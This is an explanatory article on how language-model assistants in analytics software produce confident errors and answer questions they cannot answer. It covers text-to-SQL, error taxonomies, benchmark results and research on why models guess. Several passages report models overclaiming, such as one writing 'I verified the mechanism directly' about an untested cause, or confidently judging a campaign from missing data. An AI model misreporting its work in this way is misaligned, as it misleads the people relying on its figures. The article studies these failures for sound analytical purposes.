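# Confident errors and out-of-scope answers from language models in analytical and forecasting software

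## How a language model is built into analytical software

An analytical assistant is a language model built into data, reporting or forecasting software. The user types a question in ordinary language, such as how much a region sold last month, and the assistant replies with a figure, chart or forecast and a short explanation. Without an assistant, an employee with a new question about the company's records usually has to build a report or ask an analyst to query the database. Microsoft, Google, Databricks, Snowflake and other vendors now offer such assistants with their data products.

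A confident error is a wrong answer given with no sign of doubt or failure. An out-of-scope question is one that the software cannot answer with its data, definitions, methods or permissions. If an assistant answers it anyway, the reply looks much like any other. How each problem arises depends on which parts of the work the language model does and which parts ordinary code does.

### Language models, prompts and tool calls

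A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on books, articles, websites and code until it is good at predicting the next word. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) explains that a program that can predict the next word can go on to produce a sentence or a whole story. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Microsoft, describing the assistant in its data platform Fabric, says the model selects a token using computed probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. The same question can therefore get a different answer the second time. The model writes the digits of "4.2 million" in the same way as the words around them, whether it is copying a result from earlier in the text or producing the digits on its own.

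The model's prompt, the text it continues, contains more than the user's question. It usually opens with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the software's maker or the customer's own data team that the user normally does not see. The instructions might state that the financial year starts in April, or that "top performers" means the salespeople with the highest revenue. Microsoft calls its own hidden instructions a "meta-prompt". Google Cloud's *Conversational Analytics API architecture and key concepts* uses the term "system instructions" and makes whoever sets up the assistant responsible for writing them.

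A model that only emits text cannot look anything up in a database, so developers give it a list of tools, which are programs it can request, and describe the inputs each one takes. To use one, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, containing the tool's name and the input values. Ordinary code reads the request, runs the program and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own"; the model receives the tool's description and result, but never its code. In the example in OpenAI's *Function calling*, a weather program returns a temperature of 25 degrees, and the model then writes a sentence giving the weather in Paris. An assistant may repeat this process many times before it replies.

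A language model's mistakes are usually called "hallucinations". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines them as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", which is roughly the everyday sense. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word's longer history. Machine translation researchers first used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. In work on summarization, it came to cover anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. It later came to mean factual error in general. These senses can conflict. Suppose a model is given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. If it is asked where Holmes lives and answers that he is fictional and has no real address, the answer is factually correct but counts as a hallucination by the summarization standard, because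 the passage does not support it.

Liu and colleagues propose first specifying a reference that determines what is true and a rule for which source takes precedence when two disagree. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to that reference. For a company's revenue, the reference includes at least the database records and the company's definition of revenue. A total can match the records exactly and still be wrong because it doesn't fit that definition, though people would disagree about whether to call this error a hallucination.

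### One question through the software

The company and figures in this example are invented, but the steps follow the vendors' own descriptions of their products. In early November 2026, the manager of a furniture company's North region opens the assistant and types, "What was our revenue last month, why did it fall, and what will next quarter bring?" The company keeps a table of orders, with one row per order and columns for the order date, invoice date, region, product line, list price, amount after discount and any refund.

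Ordinary code first assembles the prompt from the manager's question, the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the schema, which is the list of the database's tables and columns. According to Databricks' *Genie Agents concepts*, the company's assistant Genie also includes descriptions of the tables and columns, sample values, example queries, and notes by the customer's staff on business rules. A big company's schema can have thousands of columns, so Microsoft's code sends only a selection, chosen using embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning.

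The language model then interprets the question. It has to separate the requests for a past figure, an explanation and a forecast. The manager didn't type exact dates or name a region, so the model also has to take "last month" as October, "our" as the North region, and "next quarter" as January to March, which is right only if one of the company's financial quarters begins in January.

The model also chooses the data and definitions, though it draws on material that people wrote. No column in the table is named "revenue". The word could mean list prices, amounts after discount, or amounts after discount and refunds, and the total for October depends on whether orders are counted by order date or invoice date. Such ambiguity is common. In explaining the design of its assistant Cortex Analyst, Snowflake (2024) noted that one raw table may hold several versions of a "sales" number, and that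 column names tend to follow the vocabulary of the engineers who load the data, while users ask in business terms. Users' wording may also differ from the values in the columns, as when a user types "USA" but the database has "United States of America".

Many companies therefore place a semantic layer between users and the raw database. This layer is a set of approved metrics, filters and links between tables. Someone has defined "revenue" there once, as a formula over particular columns, so the model only has to match the manager's word to that entry. Suppose the definition here is the amount after discount, less refunds, by order date.

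Next the model writes the computation. For the October figure this is text-to-SQL, the translation of a plain-language question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The result might be:

```sql
SELECT SUM(discounted_amount - refund)
FROM orders
WHERE region = 'North'
  AND order_date >= '2026-10-01'
  AND order_date < '2026-11-01';
```

The query takes the North region's orders dated in October, subtracts the refund from the discounted amount on each, and adds up the results. According to Databricks' *Use a Genie Agent to explore business data*, Genie's model builds such a query by identifying the relevant columns and instructions, planning the SQL, and then combining the parts into a single query.

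The manager's "why" question is harder to translate into a query. Databricks lists "What were the sales this quarter?" among the questions that Genie can answer and "Why were sales low this quarter?" among those it cannot. For complex questions about causes, Databricks directs users to Agent mode, a slower setting in which the model draws up a research plan, runs several queries and revises the plan as results come in. For the manager's question, the queries might compare September with October by product line, by customer and by number of orders. Google Cloud's *Conversational analytics overview* for its database service BigQuery describes a shorter method, in which the model writes SQL that calls a ready-made function for finding the "key drivers" of a change. A breakdown by product line shows where sales fell, but judging whether that explains the fall requires more than a query.

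For the forecast, the model calls a statistical model, a program that fits the trend and seasonal pattern in past figures and extends them forward. Omni's *Generating forecasts with AI* describes how this works in the company's reporting software. The assistant fetches the past values, running a new query if needed, and deterministic functions, which return the same output for the same input, compute the projection. If the request extends past the current period, the software first forecasts the rest of that period from daily data and then forecasts the periods after it. This way, the manager's question takes two forecasts, one for the rest of October to December and another for January to March. Other vendors offer similar tools. Gella and Karmarkar (2025), for example, announced a BigQuery forecasting tool that developers can attach to their own assistants. *LLM Agents for Time-Series*,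 a survey of 47 papers by Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), reports that systems that reason about such data commonly separate planning from computation, with the language model coordinating and specialized tools or sub-agents doing the numerical analysis.

Ordinary code runs the computation. According to Microsoft's *Copilot in Power BI integration*, a parser in one part of Power BI first tests whether the model's query will run, and if it will not, the software asks the model for another. Genie's queries are read-only and reach only the records that the person asking has permission to see. The database then does exactly what the query specifies. In the example, it returns $4.8 million for September and $4.2 million for October, and the breakdown shows that garden furniture accounts for $0.4 million of the $0.6 million fall. The forecasting function returns $13.1 million for January to March,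 with a likely range of $11.9 million to $14.3 million.

Last comes the phrasing, and the language model does it. Code places the results in a fresh prompt and calls the model again, asking for a summary. The manager reads:

> Revenue in the North region was $4.2 million in October, down 12.5% from September, mainly because of weaker garden furniture sales. Revenue next quarter should be about $13.1 million.

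The model copied the $4.2 million from the database's result. The 12.5% appeared in none of the results, so the model calculated it while writing. "Mainly because" is the model's interpretation of a breakdown. The reply omits the range around the forecast, which was in the prompt. Errors can occur at this step, as at each earlier one.

### Where the figure comes from

In the example, the model wrote a query and a database computed the total. Analytical software also uses two other arrangements, one that leaves more to the model and one that leaves less.

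At one extreme, the model writes the figure itself. Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* describes an Excel function that works this way. The user enters a formula such as `=COPILOT("Classify sentiment", B2:B100)`, and Excel sends the text and the contents of those cells to a language model and puts the reply in the sheet. The function can search the web, but it has no access to the rest of the workbook. If the manager pasted two years of monthly revenue into column B and used the function to ask for next quarter's, it would return a number without running a forecasting program. The manager would see that number in a cell beside other values, and the formula behind it would show the request but no calculation.

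In reporting software, the arrangement in the example is more common. The model writes a query or a program, and ordinary code executes it. The program need not be SQL. Simchi-Levi and colleagues describe planning software in which a user asks what it would cost if one retailer could take products only from one factory. The language model writes that condition as a small addition to the company's existing mathematical model of its supply chain, and an optimization program computes a new plan to compare with the old one. The company's data need not pass through the language model. Genie, which uses this arrangement, shows the user a short summary, a table of results and often a chart. An expandable section explains the steps in plain language, and a "Show code" button reveals the SQL. The figures are the code's actual output, though quite possibly no one has read the code.

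In the most restricted arrangement, the model only selects among computations that people wrote. Google Cloud's *Conversational analytics overview* for its reporting product Looker gives the clearest account. The model chooses which fields, filters, sort order and limits to use. Looker then writes the SQL from the definitions in its semantic layer, including the rules for joining tables, and runs it. For a question about the North region's October revenue, the model would supply little more than the metric, the region and the month. The model can request up to 100 sample values from a column or search for near matches to find the exact spelling of a filter value. Genie can also answer expected questions with queries and functions that an editor has prepared. The user can open the query or function behind such an answer to see the values the model filled in and, for a function, its author's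 comments.

Apart from who computes the figure, assistants also differ in how much they do unprompted. *Data Agents* (2026) grades this on a scale from L0 to L5, modelled on the levels of driving automation. Systems at L1 suggest a query but have no contact with the database, those at L2 can reach databases and run code, and those at L3 are meant to carry out whole chains of data processing under human supervision. At L1, the user sees the query before any figure exists, whereas an L2 system can run the query first. Microsoft's assistant shows the query first when a user asks it to write code, but when a user asks it a question about data, it runs the query at once and shows the result.

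Products combine these arrangements. Looker's assistant answers most questions by selecting from written definitions, and has an advanced setting in which the model writes Python programs. In the products described here that report in sentences, a language model also writes the sentences, however the figures were produced. The manager's two-sentence reply could therefore contain a revenue total from an approved formula, a percentage that the model worked out as it wrote, and a forecast from a statistical program, with no difference in formatting to distinguish them.

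## What a confident error is and how often it occurs

A confident error is a reply that answers the user's question incorrectly, judged by the organization's own definitions, and gives no warning. For example, suppose the manager's assistant had added up list prices and reported October revenue of $5.1 million instead of $4.2 million. The query would have run normally, and the sentence would have looked the same apart from the figure.

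### Where the boundaries lie

If a query names a column that does not exist, the database returns an error message and no number. The user loses time but gets no false answer. A query can also run and return nothing, as when it filters for "USA" in a table that uses "United States of America". A user who sees the empty table can tell that something may be wrong, but if the assistant writes "There were no sales in the USA last month", it has made a confident error.

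An assistant that declines to answer a question cannot make a confident error, but it is of little use if it declines often. A hedge counts as a warning when it identifies the doubtful part of the answer, as in "$5.1 million, if revenue means list prices before discounts". A notice under every reply that AI can make mistakes does not count, because it also appears under correct answers.

Errors in the source data are a separate problem. If a clerk entered a $4,000 order as $40,000, a correct query returns a total that is $36,000 too high, and a human analyst running that query would report the same figure. The distinction is less clear when the data contain evidence of the fault. Hex's *Introducing DataBench*, from a company that sells analytics software, describes a test in which an invented retailer had renamed a sales channel without updating its older records, so mobile orders seemed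 to collapse. In 31 of 32 runs, the model found the renaming and corrected the trend. An assistant that reported a collapse would have made a confident error, because the database contained evidence that the collapse wasn't real.

A confident error can also be an accurate number for the wrong metric. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches nominal GDP when the user wanted real GDP, which is adjusted for inflation. The figure is accurate and appears in the official table, but it is a confident error if the reply presents it as real GDP. If the reply labels it as nominal GDP, a reader who knows the difference may catch the mistake.

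A model can report correct figures and invent a cause for them. Hex asked whether orders that ship in several boxes generate more support tickets. Claude Opus 5, at its highest effort setting, did the arithmetic correctly but concluded that each extra parcel gives customers another chance to complain. The retailer's warehouse splits orders when stock is short or scattered, and those conditions cause delays and complaints by themselves. The data could not distinguish between the two explanations, yet the model wrote, "I verified the mechanism directly". The "mainly because" in the furniture manager's reply is a milder version of the same problem.

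Many confident errors begin as silent errors, which are computations that run without failing but do not answer the question asked. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) calls them "deceptive failures". A silent error becomes a confident error when the assistant reports the result without a warning. Other confident errors involve no faulty computation, as when the model misinterprets a correct result or states a figure that no computation produced.

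### Kinds of error

*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) presents a system for holding queries to approved definitions. The paper sorts the errors of analytical assistants into eight kinds, with examples from car dealerships and their repair shops. The table adds a ninth kind, the fabricated value, with an invented example.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | The query uses a table or column that does not exist | It reads net revenue from a dealer profit summary that the database lacks |
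| Metric | The model invents or changes a business formula | It calculates "customer lifetime value", which the company has never defined |
| Join | The query links tables in an invalid or unapproved way | It links vehicles directly to the lines of repair orders |
| Grain | The query counts or adds at the wrong level of detail | It counts the lines of repair orders as repair orders |
| Filter | The query omits a condition that the metric requires | It includes warranty and internal work in revenue from paying customers |
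| Security | The query ignores limits on what the user may see | It gives a regional user figures for dealers nationwide |
| Explanation | The reply gives a cause without evidence | It blames a fall in revenue on staffing |
| Cost | The query does far more work than the question needs | It scans every transaction table with no date limit |
| Fabricated value | The model writes a figure that no record or calculation supplied | It gives a refund rate of 3% when no query has returned one |

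These kinds of error differ in how easily they go unnoticed. Schema errors are usually noticed because a database rejects a column that does not exist. A wasteful query may still return the right figure. A query with a security error may too, but the user should not have received that figure. Metric, join, grain and filter errors are the most likely to produce a wrong number that looks plausible, because the database cannot detect them.

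A model can include a filter in its query but make it too loose. In *AIM-Text-to-SQL Benchmark*, Sarı asked eight models which state Mercer University is in. Two of them searched for any institution with "Mercer" in its name, so they also returned Mercer County Community College in New Jersey.

A fabricated value has no query to inspect. The 12.5% fall in the furniture manager's reply is a borderline case. The model worked it out as it wrote, and the figure was right, but the software would also have displayed 15% if the model had written that.

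### A grain error in two small tables

Suppose a repair shop keeps one table with a row for each repair order and another with a row for each item on the bill. In October it closed three orders:

| order_id | closed |
|---|---|
| 101 | 2026-10-03 |
| 102 | 2026-10-14 |
| 103 | 2026-10-27 |

The bills for those orders had six lines:

| order_id | item | amount |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Brake pads | $180 |
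| 101 | Brake fluid | $20 |
| 101 | Labour | $300 |
| 102 | Oil change | $100 |
| 103 | Tyres | $480 |
| 103 | Wheel alignment | $120 |

The shop's manager asks, "How many repair orders did we close in October, and what was the average bill?" The dates are in the first table and the amounts in the second, so the model has to join them:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) AS repair_orders,
       AVG(l.amount) AS average_bill
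FROM orders o
JOIN order_lines l ON l.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE o.closed >= '2026-10-01'
  AND o.closed < '2026-11-01';
```

The join produces one row per line, so order 101 appears three times and order 103 twice. The database counts six rows and averages the six amounts. The assistant reports that the shop closed 6 repair orders with an average bill of $200. The correct answer is 3 orders with an average bill of $400. Both answers give a total of $1,200, so a manager who checked the reply against the month's takings would find that they matched.

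The query should use `COUNT(DISTINCT o.order_id)` to count each order once, then divide the sum of the amounts by that count to get the average. Pillai's system requires the distinct count for any metric that counts or averages repair orders. The duplication, which database engineers call fan-out, can also inflate sums of money. If the orders table also held a $50 inspection fee for each order, adding up the fees after the join would give $300 instead of $150.

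If each October order had had only one line, the faulty query would have returned the right count and average. The reply would then have been correct, not a confident error, but the same query would fail in the first month when an order had two lines. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *ParSEval* that testing a query on a single fixed database misses such errors, which may appear only when the data contain duplicates or missing values. Their program generates extra test databases to find one on which the model's query and the reference query give different results. Most text-to-SQL benchmarks compare results on fixed data, so they can count a faulty query as correct.

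### Errors that carry over between questions

Pillai's list covers one question at a time. In a longer session, users change definitions, try out assumptions and go back to earlier versions. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongDS-Bench*, turned published data-analysis notebooks into 68 sessions averaging 33 requests each, and found three further kinds of error:

- In a *state management error*, the model uses the wrong version of the analysis. If the furniture manager asks for October revenue without garden furniture "just for comparison", and the assistant also leaves garden furniture out of the next answer, it has made this error.
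- In a *cascade error*, the model handles the current request correctly but builds on a wrong result from earlier in the session.
- In a *context memory error*, the model fails to recall or use something relevant from earlier.

Together these made up between 52% and 69% of each model's failures, and cascade errors were the most common. A user who inspected only the latest step of a cascade would find nothing wrong with it. The best of the five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48% of requests correctly on average. Across the models, accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a session. The models also took fewer steps per request as sessions went on, which Xu and colleagues think made early mistakes less likely to be discovered. Newer models have since replaced all five, and the error rates are likely to change sooner than the kinds of error.

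### Silent errors in official statistics

Most benchmarks report one accuracy score, which doesn't distinguish a crash from a plausible wrong number. Necula counted the two separately. The test had 30 questions about data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, such as the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates. Claude Sonnet 5 answered each question by writing a Python program that fetched and processed the data. In September 2026, Necula ran every question three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

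| Condition | What the model received | Programs that ran | Exactly correct | Silent errors among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The question, the dataset's name and the required output format; one attempt | 71 | 25 | 46 of 71 (65%) |
| B | The same, plus a card explaining the dataset's categories, codes and units; one attempt | 69 | 46 | 23 of 69 (33%) |
| C | The same as B, but up to three attempts, with error messages after a failure | 90 | 69 | 21 of 90 (23%) |
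| D | The same as B, but up to three attempts, with only the original request repeated after a failure | 87 | 69 | 18 of 87 (21%) |

To be exactly correct, an answer needed the right dataset, filters, values, unit and shape (a single number, a series or a ranking, depending on the question). A silent error was valid output that got at least one of these wrong.

The card reduced silent errors the most. Without it, the model often chose the wrong codes for the population or measure, and 39 of the 90 runs had wrong filters. With it, only 4 did. Extra attempts raised correct answers from 46 to 69 but barely reduced silent errors, which went from 23 to 21 in condition C and 18 in condition D. The software retried only programs that failed visibly, so it never retried one that ran but returned the wrong unit. The error messages made no measurable difference to correctness, since conditions C and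 D both had 69 correct answers.

Some of the silent errors would hardly mislead a person. Of the 18 in condition D, 7 had the wrong unit, 6 the wrong shape, 3 the wrong filters and 2 the wrong values. Confusing a percentage with percentage points can change a conclusion, but a reader may still find the right figure in an answer of the wrong shape. Formatting also affected the scores in an earlier run, where Necula's instructions left out some requirements that the scoring program enforced. Condition C scored 53% in that run and 77% after Necula added them.

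In another respect the test was easier than ordinary use, because every question named the dataset to use. The 21% is a rough guide at best, because the test covered 30 questions and one model, and Necula had switched off the model's extended reasoning. The test does show that programs that run without errors can still give wrong answers fairly often, even when the model has good documentation.

### Scores on company databases

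Language models did poorly in the first tests on large company databases. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 17.1% of the problems in XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, whose databases often have more than 1,000 columns. GPT-4o solved 10.1%, compared with 86.6% on the original Spider benchmark, which has simpler databases. Chen, Wenz and colleagues (2024) also found in *BEAVER* that models performed poorly on questions from the query histories of private data warehouses.

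Those scores are now out of date. By February 2026, a system that combined Gemini 3 Pro with a semantic layer had reached 94.15% on Spider 2.0-Snow, the portion of the benchmark hosted on Snowflake, according to *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

A company that installs such an assistant should not expect it to be wrong only 6% of the time, partly because benchmark answer keys contain many errors. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) audited two widely used benchmarks and found annotation error rates of 62.8% in Spider 2.0-Snow and 52.8% in BIRD. A high score may therefore partly reflect agreement with a faulty key. Faulty keys can also make models look worse than they are. Alrashed and colleagues examined apparent failures on the original Spider, BIRD and a third benchmark, and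 found that more than two-thirds were mistakes in the benchmarks.

The databases in public benchmarks also differ from many that companies use. Their column names often resemble the words in the questions. Khoeurn and colleagues replaced the names in 30 databases with codes such as "c_06e4c", and the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro, without the tool that reveals the real names, fell from 76.8% to 22.2%. Varadharajan, Yadav and colleagues wrote 900 questions for the database of the software company DevRev, where a single cell can hold a whole list of records (*A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas*, 2026). Their own system, designed for such databases, answered 91.7% correctly, and the next best answered about 37%.

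Sarı published scores in November 2026 for BIRD, a benchmark that does not use company data, after removing questions with suspect answer keys. Claude Opus 5.5 got 87.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 got 86.4% and Gemini 4 Argon got 78.6%, each on only the questions for which it had first picked the right database. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the human score on the full benchmark as 92.96%.

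### Questions from working analysts

Benchmark questions tend to be more precise than the ones people type at work. *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* (Brown, 2026) instead tested 28 models on 201 questions that employees of the database company ClickHouse had asked its internal assistant, using an anonymized copy of the company's data. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 76.6%.

Brown also sorted the failures by cause. Only four models had failures because their code crashed. For every model with a substantial number of failures, the most common cause was a wrong plan for the analysis, which accounted for 53% to 82% of that model's failures. Seven of the ten best models attempted every question. Even the best models failed on roughly a quarter of the questions, and most of those failures were analyses that ran and gave a wrong result. Some of the replies may have included a warning, so the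 share of confident errors could be lower. The answer key may also contain errors, because Brown accepted an answer as correct when at least two of three models reached it independently, and two models can make the same mistake.

Models score lower when a question calls for judgment. Hex's benchmark has 100 tasks set in its invented retailer, whose data has five columns that could plausibly be called revenue. The models passed 75% of the tasks that asked for facts and 66% of those that asked for a decision or a finished piece of work. On ten tasks with an obvious but wrong answer, they passed 54%. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with older models, which scored much lower on questions about why something had happened than on questions about what had happened. About 20% of the failures on its open-ended tasks came when the model had to draw conclusions from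 its results.

Hex also asked whether a marketing campaign in the Midwest had been worth its cost. The model answered confidently that it had not, although the data needed to judge the campaign did not exist. Brown's 201 questions include no cases like this, because Brown removed questions that the copied database could not answer.

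## Why models answer when they should decline

When Hex asked whether the Midwest campaign had been worth its cost, the correct reply was that the data could not show this. A model can write that reply as easily as a verdict, but models often write the verdict. One explanation is that learning to predict text makes plausible false statements likely, and the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing. OpenAI published this argument in September 2025, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues revised it for *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

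In one example, three assistants were asked what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered a mathematical term, Claude an investment fund and DeepSeek a form of group buying. All three were wrong, and none replied "I don't know" or asked where the term came from.

### Errors that come from learning to predict text

The first part of the argument concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The result is a base model, which developers then train further to follow instructions and answer questions. Kalai and colleagues start from three premises:

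- The training text contains no errors. Real training text does contain them, so real models should do worse.
- Every plausible text is either valid or an error. "I don't know" counts as valid.
- Pretraining pushes the model's probabilities towards those of the training text.

They then compare writing valid text with recognizing it. In the recognition task, which they call "Is-It-Valid", a classifier labels each text as valid or as an error. Half of the texts come from the training data and are therefore valid. The other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. If the probability is above a cut-off, the label is "valid", and otherwise it is "error". The cut-off is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. A model that does badly at this task must also write errors:

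> err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **err** is the probability that a text written by the model is an error.
- **err_iiv** is the probability that the classifier mislabels a text in the Is-It-Valid task.
- **|V|** and **|E|** are the numbers of valid texts and of possible errors. Most factual questions have far more wrong answers than right ones, so |V|/|E| is usually small.
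- **δ** (delta) measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the cut-off and the total probability of those same texts in the training distribution.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies that the model generates errors. It may label an error as valid because the model gives that error a probability above the cut-off of 1/|E|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the recognition task, so the model generates this one more than twice as often as it appears in the task. The classifier may also label a valid text as an error because the model gives that text a probability no higher than the cut-off. Together, valid texts below the cut-off make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. If the model gives texts below the cut-off about as much total probability as the training distribution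 does, the rest of that probability must go to errors.

Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training data and, for now, that every reply must be a date. One date is right and 364 are wrong. With no information about the birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. It mislabels only the right date, which makes up half of the task, so its error rate, err_iiv, is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The model's error rate must therefore be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

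The bound holds for any model, but it matters only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes δ small. If a model gave too much total probability to the texts above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training rewards better predictions. They compare this to checking whether a weather forecaster's average predicted chance of rain matches the share of days on which it rains. A chart in OpenAI's version shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

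If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to give wrong dates for at least about 20% of birthdays. They draw on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings are of species seen only once, about 20% of later sightings should be of species the birdwatcher has not yet seen. Similarly, the number of birthdays that appear once indicates how many questions will be about people whose birthdays never appear. The exact bound also subtracts δ and a few small terms. With a billion training examples, the small terms come to about one percentage point, which leaves 19% minus δ.

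Models seldom get country capitals wrong, as expected for facts that training data mention repeatedly. But they have often invented references to books and articles, even though real titles are usually mentioned several times too. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. A model can also be poorly suited to a task. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and answered correctly.

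### What the bound does not prove

A finished product can avoid errors despite the bound. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes none. If the training text always gives a date, this model puts all its probability on a reply that the text never contains, so δ equals 1 and the lower limit on errors falls below zero. The model avoids errors by being badly calibrated, and developers can train a model in that direction after pretraining. OpenAI's version gives the more useful example of a program that answers from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. An analytical assistant that can only select from approved metrics is close to this design.

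Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. One of their proofs lists all possible models and defines the true answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second on the second, and so on. Another uses the halting problem, the fact that no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Both proofs count any reply that differs from the true answer as a hallucination, and the second allows only "yes" and "no". They show that no model can answer every question correctly, but not that a model has to answer the questions it would get wrong.

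### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

If models can decline, developers could train them to do it more often, but the usual benchmarks arguably discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore has a better expected score than declining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. For example, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns nothing.

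Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions could still put "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. Their results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how this affects a ranking:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
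|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

GPT-5-mini has lower accuracy than o4-mini, even though o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers. The difference does not reflect greater knowledge in o4-mini, since GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2% when both were instructed to make their best guess.

The same scoring can make an improvement look like a setback. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers for all four but also lowered their accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. The models were also overconfident when told that wrong answers would be heavily penalized. All four scored below zero, so they would have done better by always declining.

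The arithmetic is sound, but showing that benchmarks cause models to guess is harder. Kalai and colleagues point out that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, training methods and model versions, but they did not test the claim directly by training otherwise identical models under different grading rules. GPT-5-mini declined nearly two-thirds of the questions despite the industry's reliance on these benchmarks, which suggests that the incentive can be overcome.

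Giving a model a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess. OpenAI notes that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing conclusive. The same is true when a model queries a database that lacks the necessary column.

### A plausible query for almost any question

A company's private figures, like the birthdays that never appear in training, can't be worked out from public text. If a model states the furniture company's October revenue without running a query, the figure will almost certainly be wrong. Most analytical assistants avoid this problem by taking figures from a database. But the company's table names, metric definitions and business rules are usually missing from the training data too, so the model has only what the software puts in the prompt and a general knowledge of SQL and business terms. That is enough to write a plausible query for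 almost any question.

Suppose the furniture manager asks for October's profit margin. The orders table contains prices, discounts and refunds but no costs, so the question is out of scope. The model could still write this query:

```sql
SELECT SUM(discounted_amount - refund) / SUM(list_price) AS profit_margin
FROM orders
WHERE region = 'North'
  AND order_date >= '2026-10-01'
  AND order_date < '2026-11-01';
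```

If revenue is $4.2 million and list prices total $5.1 million, the database returns 82% in a column called "profit_margin". This figure is the share of list prices that the company kept after discounts and refunds, not its profit margin. The assistant avoids this mistake only if the model detects that the costs are missing and reports it.

Kalai's theory covers only part of this problem. Under the theory, whether a reply is an error depends only on the prompt and the reply. OpenAI acknowledges that this leaves out errors that depend on what the user meant. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones does not count as an error. A revenue figure based on list prices would not count either if the prompt did not include the company's definition of revenue. The point about grading applies more easily. Brown's benchmark, for example, leaves out unanswerable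 questions, so a model could never gain by declining.

A biology test is closer to the case of a metric that a company has never defined. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models by giving them 200 invented species names to classify. The prompt allowed "NA" for unknown species, but the models still gave a classification in 33.6% of the 11,399 responses. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for the small model Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5-nano did slightly better than the larger GPT-5, which rejected 97.5% of the names. Allowing models to decline is therefore enough for some but has little effect on others.

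### How a model comes to answer or decline

Two studies from 2026 looked for the internal causes of this difference. In the first, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether models use a form of confidence when they decline. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 questions with four possible answers each, and it got 63.7% right. The researchers measured its confidence from the probability of the option it chose, adjusted to match how often such choices were right. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining and a warning that some might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

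This time GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its confidence in the first round predicted whether it would decline, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, subject matter or the availability of relevant information. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline. Declining improved its results only slightly, raising accuracy among the questions it answered from 63.7% to 69.1%.

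Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence causally affects whether it declines by changing that confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They recorded the model's internal activity on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions and calculated the average difference between the two groups. Adding this difference to the activity on new questions made the model act as if it were more confident, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The model declined 66.5% of questions at the lowest confidence setting and 7.0% at the highest. The researchers attributed about two-thirds of this change to shifts in confidence and about a quarter to a change in how the model used its confidence.

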